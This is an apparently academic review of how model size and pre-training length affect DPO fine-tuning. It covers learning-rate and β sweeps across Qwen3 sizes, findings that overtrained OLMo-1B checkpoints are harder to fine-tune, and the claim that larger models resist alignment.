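| 4B | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 8B | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
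| 14B | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 |

For chat, the best learning rate was at least ten times lower in the three larger models than in the two smaller ones. The fixed benchmarks show no such trend. For the 8B model, the best rate for the benchmarks was ten times the best rate for chat, so the right setting depends on what the developer wants to improve, even for a single model.

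The way the optimiser updates weights could plausibly explain the trend in chat, though Mahadik and colleagues don't test this. These runs used a version of Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by an amount set mostly by the learning rate, whatever the overall size of the gradient. Larger models are usually wider, so each internal value is a sum over more weights. If many of those weights shift in a consistent direction, the same learning rate changes the output more than in a smaller model.

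The best β hardly changed with model size. It was 0.01 at every size when all the benchmarks were combined, but that was also the lowest value tested, so the true optimum could be lower. Several of the best learning rates were also at the edge of the range tested. Each setting had only one training run, and the two judge models' rankings of the settings at 0.6B had a weak negative correlation of −0.27, so the best chat setting identified for that size is unreliable.

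The preference data mattered as much as size. When Mahadik and colleagues trained the same SFT models on UltraFeedback instead of their original pairs, the highest learning rate in the shared grid, $4\times10^{-6}$, did best overall at every size. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting for one dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. This may be partly because one pass over UltraFeedback took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the original data, so each update could be larger before the total change became excessive.

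### When fixed settings make a model look unsuited to DPO

With the best settings, DPO raised the 4B model's Elo rating for chat 176 points above that of its SFT version, enough to win 73 per cent of direct comparisons. The worst settings left it about 295 points below the best result and about 119 points below the SFT version, which would then win roughly two in three comparisons. A researcher who had tried only the worst settings might have concluded that the model was unsuited to DPO.

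Comparing models of different sizes can be unfair even when they all use the same settings. For each model, Mahadik and colleagues score nine shared settings from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with β at 0.01 scored 0 for both the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but 0.997 for the 4B model and 0.287 for the 8B model. Someone who used this setting throughout could conclude that DPO suits small models, fails at 4B and partly recovers at 8B, even though much of that pattern would come from the learning rate.

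Even models of similar size can need different settings. The rankings of the nine settings for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B had a correlation of −0.67, so settings that worked well for one tended to work badly for the other. The correlation between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B was −0.40. This makes Thakkar and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every model more worrying.

The exact performance drops are less certain than the general pattern. The paper lists the same best shared setting for the 8B and 14B models, yet it reports two different drops, 0.028 and 0.251, when each model's best setting is applied to the 4B model. Either one of the reported values or selections is wrong, or the comparisons used different sets of scores.

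DPO's own measurements are unreliable for tuning. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave a result about halfway between the best and worst on average, and for the 0.6B model it picked the worst setting for chat. Reward accuracy during training was a good guide for the two smallest models, but for the three largest it was weakly or negatively related to the benchmark results. The larger models could evidently learn to rank the answers in each pair without writing better ones, as in the Pythia experiments.

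Short trial runs worked better. After about 30 per cent of training, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for the 0.6B model and 0.63 for the 14B model. For the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished best. A study of several base models could therefore tune each one separately without training every setting to completion.

### Longer pre-training and fragile weights

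More pre-training nearly always makes a base model better at predicting text and can also improve coverage. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can make the fine-tuned model worse. They took public checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the same data. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates, kept the best, and averaged three runs.

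Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on HH-RLHF, it was up to 3 per cent worse on AlpacaEval and more than 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks, which put it level with a checkpoint that had half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

These experiments did not test preference training. They used only the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, as examples for ordinary SFT. The other fine-tuning data were instructions with answers, and questions about images. The results therefore show that longer pre-training can harm the SFT stage that usually comes before DPO, but they do not show that it makes DPO itself less effective.

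Their explanation is that pre-training gradually makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had trained longer. These experiments avoided a complication in the OLMo comparison, whose checkpoints came from different points in one learning-rate schedule.

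A simplified linear network shows how extra learning can backfire. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength $s$ removes $s^2$ from the error, but it also gives noise in the weights another way to disturb the output, which adds $c\,s$. The constant $c$ grows with the width of the network and the amount of noise. The net change in error is

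$$(c-s)\,s.$$

With $c=0.5$, learning a feature of strength 2 reduces the error by 3, and learning one of strength 1 reduces it by 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.25 increases the error by about 0.06, though it would have reduced the error without noise. Pre-training therefore helps until the remaining features are too weak to be worth the added fragility, and this point comes earlier when the changes to the weights are larger.

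A lower learning rate can protect a fragile model, but it also limits what the model learns. In the small-model experiments, choosing the best rate for each task prevented the damage in some cases but not others. On two classification tasks, models with very long pre-training got worse even at the task they were fine-tuned for.

DPO may do less of this damage than SFT, because it usually makes smaller updates. The best DPO learning rates in the Qwen3 study were about 4 to 75 times lower than the SFT rate. But a developer who runs DPO after SFT starts with a model that SFT may already have damaged. Sensitivity is unlikely to explain why the larger Qwen3 models needed lower learning rates for chat. If all five models were trained on similar amounts of text, the smallest had the most pre-training for its size and should have been the most fragile.

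The OLMo effect may also be specific to small models or extreme amounts of text. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7B OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The effect began in OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. If the effect depends on that ratio, it would begin in a 7B model at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion, is close to that, but nobody has established that the same ratio applies to models of different sizes.

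### Whether larger models return to their earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that size and long pre-training cause a different problem. They claim that models have "elasticity", meaning that they tend to keep their pre-trained behaviour during alignment and, once aligned, quickly return towards it when fine-tuned again on a little contrary data. In their experiments, elasticity increased with both model size and the amount of pre-training data.

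Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Take a model that has learned from a huge pre-training dataset and a small alignment dataset, and add a still smaller amount of new data. The theorem says how much the model's fit to each of the first two datasets changes, up to a constant factor:

$$\frac{\text{change in fit to alignment data}}{\text{change in fit to pre-training data}}\approx\frac{\text{size of pre-training data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}.$$

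If a model is pre-trained on a trillion tokens and aligned on 100 million, its pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than its alignment data. Training it on new data would barely affect what it learned in pre-training, but could erase much of its alignment. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and usually doesn't include the pre-training text. The theorem also covers only next-token training and has no preference loss, although Ji and colleagues include DPO among the methods whose effects they consider superficial. DPO changes the relative odds of two responses instead of fitting a body of text, so the number of preference pairs has no obvious place in the formula.

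Elasticity also affects how long alignment lasts more than how much a model initially gains from it. A large model could improve greatly under DPO and still lose the improvement after a little further fine-tuning. Only the initial resistance would directly reduce DPO's benefit, and developers could partly offset it with more preference pairs or a lower β.

Ji and colleagues find that longer pre-training makes models resist change, while Springer and colleagues find that it makes them fragile, but the two groups measured different things. Springer and colleagues changed the weights by a roughly fixed amount and found that models with longer pre-training lost more of their original ability. Ji and colleagues looked at which behaviour survives when a model is trained on new data. Both findings could be true of alignment, because a model whose outputs are very sensitive to its weights might also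 lose its most recent training easily. They conflict more directly over pre-trained abilities, which should be well protected according to the compression theorem but which OLMo-1B partly lost.

### Whether a stronger base model gains more

A stronger base model can perform better after DPO without having gained more from it. The 1B Pythia model performed much worse than the larger two after DPO, but it was probably worse before DPO as well.

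It is reasonable to expect stronger models to gain more from DPO, because they have more room to learn preferences without side effects and are more likely to be able to write the good answers that DPO has to make more common. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, it helped an 8B Llama on some tasks but did little for the 1B and 3B versions. This fits that expectation, although part of the difference could again come from the settings.

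Other evidence points the opposite way. A strong model has less to learn from a fixed set of pairs, and Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs whose rejected answers were better than its own. In the one-word experiments by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, preferred answers lost the most probability in Llama-3-8B, the largest model. A base model can even improve on every benchmark and still give a worse result after fine-tuning, as happened with OLMo-1B.

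"Stronger" also covers both model size and length of pre-training, which can vary separately. Larger Pythia models were more resistant to over-optimisation, while pre-training OLMo-1B on more text made it easier to damage. Researchers could separate the two effects by running DPO from several of OLMo's public pre-training checkpoints at 1B and 7B, with and without SFT first, and tuning the learning rate and β each time. If the 3-trillion-token 1B checkpoint gained less from DPO than earlier ones only when SFT came first, SFT would be the cause of the damage, not DPO.
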